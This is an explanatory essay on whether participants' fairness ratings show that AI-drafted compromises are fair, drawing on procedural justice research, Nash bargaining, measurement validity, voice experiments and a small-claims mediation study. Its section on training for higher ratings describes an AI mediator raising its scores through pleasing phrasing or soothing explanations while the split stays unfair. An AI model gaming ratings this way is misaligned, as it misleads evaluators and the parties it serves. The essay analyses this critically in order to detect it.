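# Do fairness ratings show that an AI-drafted compromise is fair?

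## What a fairness rating is supposed to measure

AI-drafted compromises are statements, settlements or deals that an AI system writes or negotiates for people who disagree. Some systems are AI mediators, which take in the parties' views and propose something they might all accept. For example, the Habermas Machine drafts group statements on political questions. Other systems bargain for one side over a price or contract terms. Researchers and developers mostly judge the results by asking the people involved whether they are satisfied, whether they agree and whether the outcome was fair.

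Suppose an AI mediator drafts a settlement between a landlord and a tenant. Both rate its fairness six out of seven, and the developer announces that the system writes fair settlements. The parties reported how they felt, but the developer's claim is about the settlement itself. That claim may well be true, but whether the ratings support it depends on which question the parties answered, what they knew at the time, and the harder question of what "fair" means in such a dispute.

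### What the surveys mix together

A participant rating is a score from someone who took part, and it can measure at least five different things. Satisfaction is how pleased the person is with the result. Agreement is whether they accept it. When the compromise is a written text, researchers usually record endorsement, which is how strongly a participant says they agree with the proposed statement. Procedural fairness is how fairly the parties reached the decision, and distributive fairness is how fair it is that each party ends up with what they get. Outcome favourability is how good the result is for the person rating it, whether or not it is fair. For example, a tenant who wrecks the kitchen and still gets the whole deposit back has a favourable outcome and is probably satisfied with it, even though he may know it is unfair.

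People do distinguish between these judgements, at least in part. Colquitt reviewed some four decades of fairness research in *Organizational Justice* (2012) and reported that hundreds of studies had found perceptions of fairness to be distinct from satisfaction with an outcome and from its favourability. In that literature, distributive fairness is the degree to which an allocation follows the appropriate norm, which varies with the setting. Employees tend to expect pay to reflect contribution. Equal shares can seem fairer where the aim is group harmony, and shares according to need where the aim is personal welfare. Procedural fairness has different criteria. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker tied it to the disputants' chance to put their case and so influence the decision. Later work added consistency, accuracy, freedom from bias and a way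 to correct mistakes. Researchers have also treated respectful treatment as a separate element, which matters here because language models can be courteous to everybody whatever terms are on offer.

The ratings still overlap. *Justice at the millennium* (2001), a meta-analysis of 183 studies, found the different kinds of fairness moderately to highly related, although each contributed separately to people's perceptions. Robert MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, cites a meta-analytic correlation of 0.64 between procedural and distributive judgements, which means the two share about 41 per cent of their variance. A high score for procedure is therefore some evidence about the split, but not strong evidence.

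Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) argued in *An integrative framework* that researchers cannot study process and outcome in isolation, because the effect of each depends on the level of the other. In the typical pattern, which MacCoun reports from their review of 45 studies, the fairness of the procedure affects people's reactions more when they rate their outcome poorly. The parties whose reactions depend most on a fair procedure are therefore often the ones who came off worse.

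Satisfaction is also a mixture of different feelings. In *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu asked 103 students, community members and negotiation practitioners what they had valued in past negotiations. Experts then sorted the answers, which fell into four groups: feelings about the terms, about oneself, about the process and about the relationship with the other side. The resulting questionnaire, the *Subjective Value Inventory (SVI)* of Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2005), opens with the question "How satisfied are you with your own outcome". A negotiator can honestly give the top rating while believing that the other side did badly. Curhan and colleagues give the example of someone pleased with an outcome that is "admittedly an unfair benefit".

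### One sale, three prices

Two people can both prefer a deal to no deal without settling how to divide the gain. For example, a seller will take no less than $30 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than $90. Any price between those limits is better for both of them than no deal. The seller gains the price minus $30, and the buyer gains $90 minus the price.

| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Product of the gains |
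|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | $5 | $55 | 275 |
| $60 | $30 | $30 | 900 |
| $85 | $55 | $5 | 275 |

Both parties would accept any of the three prices rather than walk away. An observer who knows only that they agreed cannot tell whether the price was $35 or $60, even though at $35 the buyer gets eleven twelfths of the total gain.

The simplest benchmark, meaning a measure of fairness that does not depend on the participants' own ratings, is equal division of the gains. The deal creates $60 of value, so each party should get $30, which requires a price of $60. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) proposed a more general rule, the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over no deal. This rule also gives a price of $60, because at a price of $60 + d the product is (30 + d)(30 − d), or 900 − d², which is largest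 when d is zero. Nash showed that the two rules agree whenever money is a good stand-in for what each side cares about.

Nash's product rule not only favours balance but is also the only rule that satisfies four conditions, which Kıbrıs (2008) sets out in a survey of bargaining theory, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. First, no other agreement should make one party better off without hurting the other. Second, parties in identical positions should get identical gains. Third, changing the units used to express a person's preferences should not change the agreement. Fourth, if some options that the parties did not choose turn out to be unavailable, the choice should stay the same.

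The two benchmarks can give different answers when a deal is more than a simple cash split. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union negotiating with a candidate country over a tariff t between 0 and 1, where the Union's payoff is 2(1 − t) and the candidate's is t. The equal-gains rule sets the tariff at two thirds, and each side gains two thirds. The Nash solution sets it at one half, so the Union gains 1 and the candidate gains one half. The equal-gains rule treats a unit of payoff as worth the same to both parties, whereas the Nash solution treats the factor of 2 as only a choice of units. Both rules are defensible, but they rest on different views about whether one person's benefit can be compared with another's. Anyone choosing a benchmark for a group statement on abortion, for example, would immediately face that question.

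Under the Nash rule, a bargainer also does worse the more he fears losing the deal, which many people would hesitate to call fair. If the bicycle seller is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of her dollar gain, and the buyer's utility is still plain dollars, the Nash price drops from $60 to $50. She then gains $20 and the buyer gains $40. Kıbrıs also describes a weighted version for bargainers of unequal power. If the seller has one twelfth of the power and both sides again value plain dollars, the price is exactly $35.

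Nash offered the rule as an account of what rational bargainers of equal skill would agree on, while others read it as advice to an arbitrator. The difference matters to anyone using the rule to test fairness, because a formula that takes unequal power as an input can accurately predict a lopsided price without justifying it. Other benchmarks include envy-freeness, which requires that nobody would rather have another person's share.

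All these calculations require knowing both sides' limits. Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences, but real bargainers don't. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu observe that a negotiator outside a classroom exercise rarely knows the best deal the other side would have accepted. The seller who gets $35 may think the buyer's limit was $40. She would then believe that they each gained $5, and could in good faith call the even split fair.

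### Four tests of the score

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea from the social sciences to researchers who work on algorithms. They begin with constructs, such as teacher effectiveness or socioeconomic status, which researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. Fairness is an "essentially contested" construct because people hold several conflicting understandings of it. Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers to say which understanding they have in mind and then to test the score against it. Of the seven aspects of validity they describe, four bear most directly on participant ratings.

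- Content validity is whether a measure captures the whole of its construct and nothing else: a survey that asks the seller only whether the mediator listened to her is a poor measure of distributive fairness, because it leaves out the price.
- Convergent validity is whether the score agrees with sound measures of the same thing, so ratings of distributive fairness across many bicycle sales should go up as the division of the $60 gets more even.
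- Discriminant validity is whether the score stays apart from measures of other things: if the seller's fairness ratings climb steadily from $35 to $60 to $85 they are following her own gain, since a rating of even division ought to peak at $60.
- Predictive validity is whether the score forecasts what ought to go with the construct, for instance whether people who call a deal fair are readier to keep to it.

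Jacobs and Wallach warn that convergence, or agreement between measures, gives a false sense of security when the measure used for comparison is poorly validated. Two satisfaction questionnaires, for example, will usually agree with each other even if neither measures what each side gave up in the compromise.

Discriminant validity is probably the most demanding of the four here. One way to check it, described in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), is to test whether a measure predicts outcomes related to its intended target better than outcomes related to something else. The method has no principled threshold for how much overlap is too much, and some overlap between fairness and favourability is legitimate. A seller who moves from $35 to $60 gets a better deal and a fairer one, so both ratings should rise, and they should diverge only above $60. An evaluator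 therefore needs ratings from both sides over a range of outcomes, and preferably several questions put to the same people. For example, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had participants in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* rate both "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair", which allows approval and fairness to be compared.

Predictive validity can be tested more often, but it is easy to read too much into it. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, ran a two-round negotiation study. Negotiators who felt better after the first round were more eager to deal with the same counterpart again, while their objective results were not associated with this eagerness. Those who felt better also did better economically in the second round, even after controlling for first-round results. The ratings were therefore useful,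 but they would predict a wish to meet again just as well if the good feelings came from the counterpart's charm. Jacobs and Wallach accordingly treat predictive validity as evidence about a score's usefulness more than about its meaning.

### When a system learns to raise the score

A rating can pass these tests and still become unreliable once people use it as a target. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of American school districts that scored teachers by changes in students' test results and let the scores influence jobs and resources. Schools manipulated their scores, and teachers taught to the test.

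We can write the rating as R = F + W, where F is how fair a draft is and W is everything else that affects the score, such as a warm tone or the relief of being finished. If F and W vary independently among ordinary drafts, those with higher ratings are fairer on average. If the system writes a hundred drafts and we keep the one with the highest rating, that draft probably has a high F and an unusually high W. If F and W follow bell curves of the same width, on average half of its rating advantage over the average draft comes from W. Training also changes what sort of drafts the system produces, and it will change them in whichever direction raises R most easily.

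In the bicycle sale, training for higher ratings is unlikely to change the price. Suppose each party's rating rises in step with their own gain. The gains always add up to $60, so the average of the two ratings is the same at $35, $60 and $85, and a system trained on that average gets no signal about how to divide the money. Better phrasing can please both sides at once, which raises the ratings without changing the split. The split may even get worse if a soothing explanation makes a lopsided price easier to accept.

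People knew this long before language models. MacCoun describes a settlement conference at which the lawyers had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that his client would refuse them because she wanted a proper hearing. The judge staged one. He put on his robe and let her give her account from the witness chair in a courtroom with no audience, and afterwards she accepted the terms. This may have been kind to her, but her acceptance was not evidence that the terms had improved, because they had not changed. An insurance executive also once asked MacCoun how to make meetings between clients and claims adjusters more formal, in order to reduce the number of contested claims.

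Stray and colleagues report that AI companies have tuned their models to tests of political neutrality, although those tests do not use human ratings. How far training would make a mediator's ratings drift from fairness depends on what else the training rewards. A developer can at least watch for this drift by using a measure that is kept out of training, such as how gains are divided in test sales where both sides' price limits are known.

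### Does free agreement settle the matter?

One respectable position holds that much of this worry is misplaced, because a compromise that every party freely endorses is fair and needs no further test. An old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, says that a willing person suffers no wrong. The parties know better than any evaluator what the terms are worth to them. The seller who takes $35 may want the bicycle out of the hall by Friday, or she may like the buyer, and negotiators do often give up money for the sake of a relationship. A formula that rates her sale as unfair leaves out these reasons. Fairness is also contested, so an evaluator who insists on equal gains has taken a side in an argument that the parties could have settled themselves. MacCoun, who does not defend empty procedures, concedes that it can seem elitist for scholars to tell ordinary people that they have misunderstood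 their own situation.

In law, this view has been held mainly in the movement for alternative dispute resolution, which favours negotiation and mediation over trials. According to *Three Things To Be Against* (2010), the movement's most devoted supporters treat "settlement" as more or less a synonym for "agreement", and think someone who opposes settlement might as well oppose autonomy.

The legal scholar Owen Fiss opposed settlement in *Against Settlement* (1984). He acknowledged that it appeals to people because it rests on both parties' consent, but replied that "consent is often coerced". His argument concerns money more than threats. A poor plaintiff may be unable to gather the information needed to predict what a court would award. She may take less because she needs the damages immediately. Or she may be unable to pay for a trial, so the defendant can work out what it would cost her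 and lower his offer by that amount. If her claim is worth $10,000 in court and she expects a trial to cost $4,000, she does no worse by accepting $6,000, so she signs. Fiss also asked whose consent counts, since lawyers, insurers and union presidents agree to terms on behalf of people who might have refused them. The same problem arises whenever a few participants approve a statement in the name of a larger group.

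*The Public Value of Settlement* answers Fiss with the example of two motorists who have a minor collision. One may be wealthier than the other, and they are under pressure to resolve the matter, yet nobody wants them to spend a lifetime in litigation over it. The example is reasonable, and it limits the charge of coercion by showing that unequal resources do not make every agreement unfair. Fiss admitted that unequal resources distort court judgments too, but he thought a judge could at least ask questions and call witnesses to offset them.

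Weak bargaining power is a problem for the benchmarks too. Suppose the seller's limit is $30 only because her rent is due tomorrow, and with a month to spare she would hold out for $70. Equal division gives a price of $60 with the $30 limit, which is less than she would accept if she had the month, and $80 with the $70 limit. A rule that divides the gains over no deal takes the parties' alternatives as given, regardless of how those arose.

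Someone with low expectations can be satisfied with a poor result without feeling any pressure. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu cite experiments in which higher aspirations led negotiators to objectively better results but left them less satisfied. Jacobs and Wallach describe a close parallel in American healthcare, where models chose patients for extra help by using the cost of their care as a stand-in for their need. Black patients with the same needs had received less care and so had cost less, and only 18 per cent of the patients one such model chose were Black. Satisfaction scores could mislead in the same way, by making a settlement look best among the people with most reason to expect a bad one.

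The two positions recommend different uses of ratings, though they are closer in practice than they sound. On the consent view, sincere endorsement is very nearly the same thing as fairness. But each party must decide to accept, with a real chance to refuse. A satisfaction score doesn't record that decision, and a mean of six out of seven can hide a party who objected. The consent view also needs evidence that the parties accepted freely. For civil settlements, Bachar's *When Silence Isn't a Choice* proposes something like the hearing before a criminal plea, to ensure that plaintiffs understand what they are giving up and enter the agreement voluntarily. Those who side with Fiss would treat the same endorsement only as evidence of acceptance, and would want a benchmark before drawing any conclusion about who got what.

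MacCoun suggests research that both camps could use. Without first deciding which outcomes are just, researchers can check whether people have an accurate picture of what happened to them. In the bicycle sale, they could ask the seller how much she thinks the buyer would have paid. If she says $40, they can tell her the buyer would have paid $90 and ask her to rate the deal again.

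## The voice experiments: being heard raises fairness ratings even when it changes nothing

The bicycle seller might rate the deal differently if she learned what the buyer would have paid, or if someone asked for her side of the story before the price was settled. Psychologists use the term "voice" for the chance to state one's views before or after a decision. People who have had a voice usually rate a decision as fairer. This is the best-known example of the fair process effect, in which people accept an outcome more readily, and rate it fairer, when they think the process was fair. An AI mediator gives people a voice because it starts by asking for their views. That may raise its fairness ratings regardless of what it does with those views.

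### Control over the argument and control over the result

Thibaut and Walker, who started this line of research, distinguished two kinds of control. Process control is the disputants' influence over which evidence and arguments are presented, and decision control is their direct power over the outcome. Two people haggling over a price have both. Disputants in mediation give up some process control to a third party but can still refuse the terms. In a trial with an advocate on each side, they keep process control, but someone else decides. They have neither kind of control when an inquisitor gathers the evidence and then rules.

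Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine conflicts and ways of resolving them. They left out words such as "lawyer" and "judge" that might have brought real courts to mind. According to MacCoun, a strong majority thought the fairest procedure was the one in which advocates argue and a third party decides. Later researchers found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts, although people in Asian countries tended to be split between this procedure and mediation. It seems that many people are willing to let a third party decide as long as they can still argue their case.

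Thibaut and Walker argued that people who must let someone else decide value a say in the evidence because it improves their chances of a favorable outcome. But in their experiments, representatives assembling evidence for each party presented a more biased selection of the available facts than a neutral third party did. The type of procedure that students rated fairest therefore did worse on a separate measure of accuracy. Thibaut and Walker recommended inquisitorial procedures for disputes about the truth and adversarial ones for conflicts of interest, but MacCoun finds this division hard to maintain in practice.

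In the late 1970s the psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues studied voice more directly by comparing people who could express an opinion with people who could not. Voice again made the procedure seem fairer. Their 1979 work also found that peers' opinions of an allocation influenced how fair it seemed.

None of this separates the feeling of being heard from its usual benefits. Someone who speaks before a decision may well change it, so a higher fairness rating could accurately reflect a better procedure.

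### Speaking after the decision

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) separated being heard from changing the outcome in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. They gave students a simulated job in which an experimenter set each student's workload, and they randomly assigned the students to three conditions. In the first, students had no chance to comment. In the second, the experimenter described a demanding schedule as tentative, invited the students' views and then announced a final schedule closer to what they had asked for. In the third, he announced his decision and said it was final, but that he would welcome their comments anyway. He listened to them, then repeated the original decision.

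Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings. Those who spoke after it gave lower ratings, but still rated the procedure significantly fairer than students who did not get to speak. Lind and colleagues concluded that voice raises fairness judgements "even when there is no chance of influencing the decision".

The important comparison here is between students who spoke too late and students who did not speak at all, because the late comments could not affect the workload. The higher ratings from students who spoke early are harder to interpret because their schedule also changed in the direction they wanted. Those ratings could reflect real influence, a lighter workload or both.

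Students who commented after the decision also felt they had more control than the silent group did, although the experimenter had told them plainly that they had none. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, point out that people in such conditions often think their words might still affect the outcome. The experiment therefore cannot prove that people value voice for its own sake. Both interpretations weaken the ratings as a measure of fairness, because the ratings rose either for reasons unconnected with influence or because students believed they had influence when they did not.

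### Why people value a hearing

Cropanzano et al. (2001) review research on workplace fairness and distinguish three accounts of why people care about it. In Thibaut and Walker's instrumental account, fair procedures matter because they help people get good outcomes.

The relational account comes mainly from Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, who proposed the group-value model in 1988. In this model, people gain a great deal from belonging to groups but can also be neglected or excluded by them, so they watch how the people in charge treat them for signs of their standing. An authority who listens signals that the speaker is a full member whose opinion counts, while one who is rude or inattentive signals the opposite. In a later version, Tyler and Lind argued that people look for a neutral procedure, a trustworthy decision maker, and the polite and dignified treatment that conveys standing.

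MacCoun reviews much evidence for this account. Fair procedure has stronger effects when people identify with the group, feel included in it or have a strong need to belong. In studies of American and Japanese workplaces, fair treatment mattered more in conflicts within a group, while a favourable outcome mattered more in conflicts between groups. If the same holds for AI mediation, voice should raise ratings more among colleagues revising a shared policy than among political opponents who don't think of themselves as one group. It may also matter whether participants see the AI mediator as acting for an institution they belong to or as outside software.

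According to the moral account, people care about fairness because it is right, even when they have nothing to gain. MacCoun cites an experiment in which American first graders, who had no stake in the matter, disapproved of a mother who punished her child for a broken vase without first asking a witness what had happened. *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) describes two studies in which researchers promised people different amounts of influence over the evaluation of their written work. The more participants appreciated the chance to speak, the more justice they perceived.

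### Everyone expects to win

Hildreth, Moore and Blader noticed that nobody had tested the most obvious part of the instrumental account, that having a voice makes people expect to get what they want. They gave 129 undergraduates five minutes to list as many uses for a cardboard box as they could, and promised $5 to the half whom a judge rated most creative. Some students then had four minutes to explain on paper why their ideas were more creative than other people's. The others learned that participants normally had this opportunity, but that they would write about their home towns instead.

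All the students then estimated their chances and rated the procedure before hearing any result. Those who had made their case were more confident of winning, by 0.51 points on a standardised scale with a standard deviation of 0.83. They also rated the procedure fairer, at an average of 6.88 out of 8, against 6.48 for the other students.

Since only half could win, giving everyone a voice could not improve everyone's chances. Hildreth and colleagues attribute this confidence to people's common tendency to notice that a circumstance helps them and forget that it helps their rivals just as much. In an earlier study by other researchers, participants put their chance of beating a fellow student at 70 per cent in a quiz on television sitcoms and at 6 per cent in one on the native plants of the Amazon, although the questions would be equally easy or hard for both players. Participants in a group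 deliberation could make the same mistake, each expecting the final statement to favour their view because the system asked for their opinion.

The data did not support false hope as an explanation for the higher fairness ratings. Voice seems to have raised people's hopes and their fairness ratings separately. Expecting to win was almost uncorrelated with perceived fairness, at 0.04 in the first experiment and 0.12 in a second one with 355 people. According to the abstract, expectations account for part of the effect of voice, but the statistical tests in both experiments found no detectable contribution.

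The second experiment also tested the relational account. It added a group who wrote about their home towns and never learned that anyone might have explained their ideas. All participants reported how valued and respected they felt.

| Condition | Perceived fairness (1–8) | Feeling valued (1–8) |
|---|---|---|
| Explained their ideas | 6.58 | 5.63 |
| Never learned of the chance to explain | 6.28 | 5.49 |
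| Learned that they would not get the usual chance | 6.09 | 5.23 |

Feeling valued helped to explain the fairness gap between students who had a voice and those who knew they had missed out, but not the gap between students who had a voice and those who had never heard of the opportunity. The relational account may therefore be better at explaining why people dislike being refused a voice than why they like being offered one. Even the positive result is tentative, because although Hildreth and colleagues assigned voice at random, they measured respect and fairness by questionnaire at the same stage, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.67. Students who enjoyed the session may have marked both higher.

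In the first experiment, the experimenter assigned winning and losing at random, without anyone grading the lists, and everyone eventually received the $5. One fairness question was whether the student's work was going to be evaluated fairly. The students who had explained their ideas gave the procedure higher marks, although nobody's work in either group was going to be evaluated. Their ratings were a sensible response to a false belief. They had every reason to think a judge would evaluate their work, and a judge who reads explanations might well do better than one who doesn't.

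Voice raised fairness ratings by about 0.4 of a point on an eight-point scale in both experiments, and accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. That is too little to make outraged people content, but it could easily decide a comparison between two AI mediators whose average scores are close.

### Judging a share without seeing the others

The effect of voice also depends on what else people know. Kees van den Bos and Allan Lind developed an explanation called fairness heuristic theory. In their account, people often have to let others decide things for them and wonder whether those others can be trusted. They judge this from the procedure and the outcome, relying on whichever they can observe. Someone who can't tell whether an outcome is fair will therefore rely more on how the decision was made.

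An outcome is especially hard to judge without knowing what other people received. Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997), in *How do I judge my outcome ...?*, found that voice had a weaker effect when people knew this. A follow-up by van den Bos, Wilke and colleagues (1998), *Evaluating Outcomes by Means of the Fair Process Effect*, likewise found weaker process effects when participants knew a comparison person's outcome. A worker who learns only that she will receive a $500 bonus may judge it by whether her manager listened to her. If she also learns that a colleague with the same record received $900, she can judge the bonus more directly.

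According to MacCoun, voice also matters less in the laboratory when people already know whether they can trust the authority, or when they learn the outcome before they learn about the procedure. It rarely stops mattering altogether. MacCoun cautions that researchers have little data on how often these conditions occur outside the laboratory, and suspects they are the exception.

A participant in AI mediation often can't easily compare her outcome with other people's. She knows what she told the system and can read the draft, but she may not see what the others wrote or how far the draft departs from their wishes. Like the bicycle seller, she may never learn the other side's limit. The order of events also gives the process more weight in her judgment, because the system asks for her views before it shows her the result. These experiments suggest that her fairness rating will depend heavily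 on how the system treated her.

Collecting ratings from everyone may not fix this. In-Mind's *Fairness Judgments*, a magazine review of the research, reports that people judging a procedure care more about what it implies for themselves than about what it implies for others. If ten participants each report that the system listened to them, the evaluator learns how each person felt treated. All ten may be unaware that the draft follows one person's submission almost word for word.

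### Cheap hearings and poor outcomes

MacCoun's main worry is that people in power can exploit these effects. Authorities can easily offer respectful treatment and a chance to speak, and use them to distract people from biased or unjust outcomes. He discusses this problem using the Marxist term "false consciousness", which means a mistaken view of one's own situation that suits those in charge. The social psychologist Ronald Cohen raised the concern in 1985 about companies that invite employees to take part in decisions. He argued that because employers and employees have conflicting interests, an employer may offer limited participation mainly to secure loyalty. MacCoun also cites the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1952 essay on confidence tricksters, who need to "cool the mark out" after a swindle by helping the victim accept the loss and go home quietly. Goffman saw the same technique in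 the complaints departments of shops.

Employers can have a large financial incentive to be seen as fair. Lind and other colleagues surveyed 996 people who had been dismissed or laid off, and found that their treatment during the dismissal predicted whether they sued better than the money they could expect to win. The researchers estimated that an employer could save $13,200 per dismissal if employees saw their treatment as honest and respectful. Actually treating them that way could achieve this and would be good for everyone, but the saving depends on what employees perceive, so an employer who convincingly faked honesty and respect would save the money too.

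Lind, Kanfer and Earley drew a similar warning from their own experiment. Their students rated the procedure fairer even though the experimenter had told them that their comments would change nothing. The researchers reasoned that a decision maker who hid this fact should get good ratings even more easily. Such concealment is probably more common than open admission.

Defenders of procedural fairness reply that people are owed a hearing, so fairness ratings should rise when they get one. Many people also choose a hearing when they could settle privately. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to shorten its court queues by sending car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to a simple, non-binding arbitration hearing. The share of cases that ended in private settlement fell from 92 to 45 per cent because so many litigants took the hearing instead, and cases took longer to finish. In surveys, litigants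 rated the chance to tell their side of the story as more important than winning or keeping costs down.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats voice as a mere trick, and it supports counting voice towards procedural fairness. It does not show that the arbitrators awarded the right sums. It also does not show that a hearing held after a final decision is fair, since a fair procedure is usually expected to allow mistakes to be corrected, and comments made at that point cannot change anything.

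Another reply is that people are not so easily fooled. The psychologist Linda Skitka found that procedure has much less influence on people who have a "moral mandate", a strong conviction that a particular outcome is right. In one of her studies with a colleague, participants judged the verdict in a criminal case. The quality of the legal process affected their opinion when the evidence was ambiguous, but if they had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction unfair however well the trial had gone. In another study, people's deeply held moral beliefs predicted better than their judgements of procedure whether they accepted court or legislative decisions that threatened those beliefs.

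MacCoun is unsure how far moral conviction protects people from being influenced by a fair process. Litigants presumably have strong feelings about the right verdict in their own cases, yet both winners and losers respond to the fairness of the process. Even if moral conviction does protect people, it protects some more than others. Someone with firm views on abortion will probably judge a group statement on it by its content, however courteously she was questioned. A tenant who doesn't know what deductions from a deposit are normal has no comparable standard, so courtesy may influence his judgment a good deal.

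Empty voice may also backfire. Hildreth and colleagues suggest that organisations should not expect too much from symbolic consultation, because asking for people's views raises their hopes of a good result, and the result may then disappoint them. People may also discount an invitation they do not believe in. Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2007), in *Procedural justice in authority relations*, report two experiments in which voice had less influence on judgements of the procedure when people depended strongly on the authority. They attribute this to dependent people assuming that the authority may not consider their views. Visible inattention can also provoke open protest. MacCoun mentions a Los Angeles strip-club owner whose lawyer addressed the city council while members plainly ignored him. An appeals court ruled that citizens were entitled to courteous treatment.

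These are reasons to doubt that empty voice always works, but they give little reason to rely on participants to detect it. In the second creativity experiment, people who lost after explaining their ideas felt better about the session than people who lost without explaining them, and they had no way of knowing that their explanations made no difference. The council members' behaviour at least revealed that the voice was empty, whereas an AI mediator can thank each participant and accurately restate what they said, whether or not any of it affects the draft.

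### Testing a system that asks first

Suppose an AI mediator asks a landlord and a tenant to describe their dispute, politely summarises each account and then fills in a standard settlement that divides the deposit equally. A second system asks the same questions just as politely, but uses the answers to work out who caused which damage. If it also proposes an equal split, the tenant sees no difference between the two systems, and an evaluator can't tell from his rating which one he used.

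An evaluator could adapt the design of the 1990 experiment to separate the effect of asking for opinions from the effect of using them. One group gives its opinions and rates a draft based on them. A second group also gives its opinions but rates a draft that the system wrote without them. A third rates that same draft without having given any opinions. Suppose the average fairness ratings are 6.0, 5.5 and 5.1 out of seven. Of the 0.9-point difference between the first and third groups, 0.4 comes from asking alone and 0.5 from using the answers. A developer who compared only those two groups would attribute the whole 0.9 to the drafting. The evaluator would have to tell the second group the truth about its draft afterwards, as was done with the students in the creativity experiments.

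An evaluator can also check influence without asking participants how they feel, by having the system write the draft again with one person's submission removed and seeing what changes. Language models often produce different wording from identical input, so a change counts only if it is larger than the usual variation between repeated drafts. A small change does not always mean that the system ignored someone, because other participants may have made the same point. But if removing a lone dissenter's submission never changes the draft, that person had a voice only in the sense that the students in the third condition did.

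The timing of the survey also matters. Tyler, Huo and Lind (1999) found that people choosing a procedure in advance wanted the one most likely to get them a good result, but once they knew the result, they judged the procedure by how it had treated them. MacCoun suggests this may be because people reconcile themselves to what they can no longer change, or because they overestimate their own self-interest beforehand and learn from experience what they value. An evaluator who surveys participants only at the end will therefore get judgements based on how they were treated. Asking again after participants have seen one another's submissions and what each side gave up would let them make the comparison that van den Bos and his colleagues found to weaken the effect of the process on fairness ratings.

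## Small-claims mediation in Albuquerque: the most satisfied group received less

The students in the voice experiments had little at stake, but a study of a small-claims court in Albuquerque, New Mexico, looked at people in real disputes. Hermann, LaFree and colleagues (1993), in *MetroCourt Project Final Report*, compared 603 cases from 1990 and 1991, of which judges had decided 323 and volunteer mediators had handled 280. They asked people how satisfied they were and recorded the sums in the settlements and judgments. Minority claimants received less money than other claimants, especially in mediation, yet they were more likely to be satisfied with the mediation process. Minority women were the most satisfied group.

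### The case against informality

The researchers were testing a 1985 argument by the legal scholar Richard Delgado and his colleagues that informal procedures expose minority parties to prejudice. Gunning (1995) explains their reasoning in *Diversity Issues in Mediation*. Americans absorb racial prejudice early in life but also learn to believe in equality, and the setting influences which of the two they act on. Court rules and public proceedings remind people of equality. Mediation is private and has few rules, and the parties are angry and often unequal in status. Delgado and his colleagues thought that a high-status party would feel freer to act on prejudice there, and that a low-status party would press a claim less forcefully.

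*The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* (LaFree and Rack, 1996) cites a 1972 experiment by Thibaut, Walker and Lind as evidence that rules can restrain bias. Male law students received a test case and a list of lawful and unlawful considerations, with instructions to use only the lawful ones. Even students who admitted a personal bias gave the unlawful ones less weight. If rules do restrain bias, gaps between ethnic groups should be wider in mediation than in court.

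### How the researchers compared the cases

The court heard civil claims of up to $5,000. The researchers picked cases at random from newly answered claims, and the chief judge wrote to the parties about free, voluntary mediation. The court sample came from cases that judges had just decided after a hearing. Claimants with lawyers turned mediation down more often, and 78 of the 323 court cases had already been through mediation without agreement, so the two samples can't quite be compared like the groups in a randomized experiment.

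The mediators worked in pairs, and half the sessions lasted 70 minutes or more. They were trained to concentrate on the process and not to give opinions on a settlement or on what a judge might award, so a claimant got no help from them in judging whether an offer was low. Interviewers telephoned the parties afterwards, usually within eight weeks, and reached 88 per cent of those in mediation and 79 per cent of those in court.

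The benchmark was a monetary outcome ratio, the amount awarded or agreed divided by the amount claimed. If a tenant sues for a $1,000 deposit and settles for $600, the ratio is 0.60. A higher ratio is better for the tenant and worse for the landlord, who is the respondent. Hermann and colleagues first subtracted from both amounts whatever the respondent had admitted owing. If the landlord admitted at the start to owing $400, the tenant won $200 of the $600 in dispute, so her ratio falls to 0.33. LaFree and Rack mainly used the simpler version because admitted liability itself varied with the type of party and the forum.

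Neither version shows what a claimant deserved, since some claimants deserved nothing. The ratio is more useful for comparing groups whose claims have, on average, about equal merit.

### Who received what

LaFree and Rack calculated these average ratios. "Anglo" is the usual term in the American Southwest for non-Hispanic white people. Hispanic people made up 88 per cent of the minority claimants.

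| Group | As claimant, court | As claimant, mediation | As respondent, court | As respondent, mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo men | 0.735 | 0.712 | 0.569 | 0.620 |
| Anglo women | 0.601 | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.485 |
| Minority men | 0.553 | 0.398 | 0.687 | 0.664 |
| Minority women | 0.653 | 0.458 | 0.754 | 0.652 |

Across all groups, claimants received an average of 0.654 of their claim in court and 0.614 in mediation, which is not a significant difference. But the gap between Anglo men and minority claimants was larger in mediation. Minority men received 0.182 less than Anglo men in court and 0.314 less in mediation, or $182 and $314 less on a $1,000 claim. For minority women, the gap with Anglo men grew from 0.082 in court to 0.254 in mediation.

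The evidence on respondents is weaker. Hermann and colleagues reported that minority respondents paid more than others, and that this difference was also larger in mediation than in court. But with the simpler ratio, the difference was smaller in mediation. Minority women paid 0.185 more than Anglo men in court and 0.032 more in mediation.

The groups ranked differently on satisfaction than on money. Anglo women paid the least as respondents in mediation but were the least satisfied group. Resolution Systems Institute's *Small Claims*, a digest of court evaluations, ranks the groups without giving percentages, so the differences may have been small. The rating that Hermann and colleagues single out measures satisfaction with the process, not the outcome. Process satisfaction was therefore a poor guide to which group got more money, though the ranking does not prove that anyone misjudged the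 outcome.

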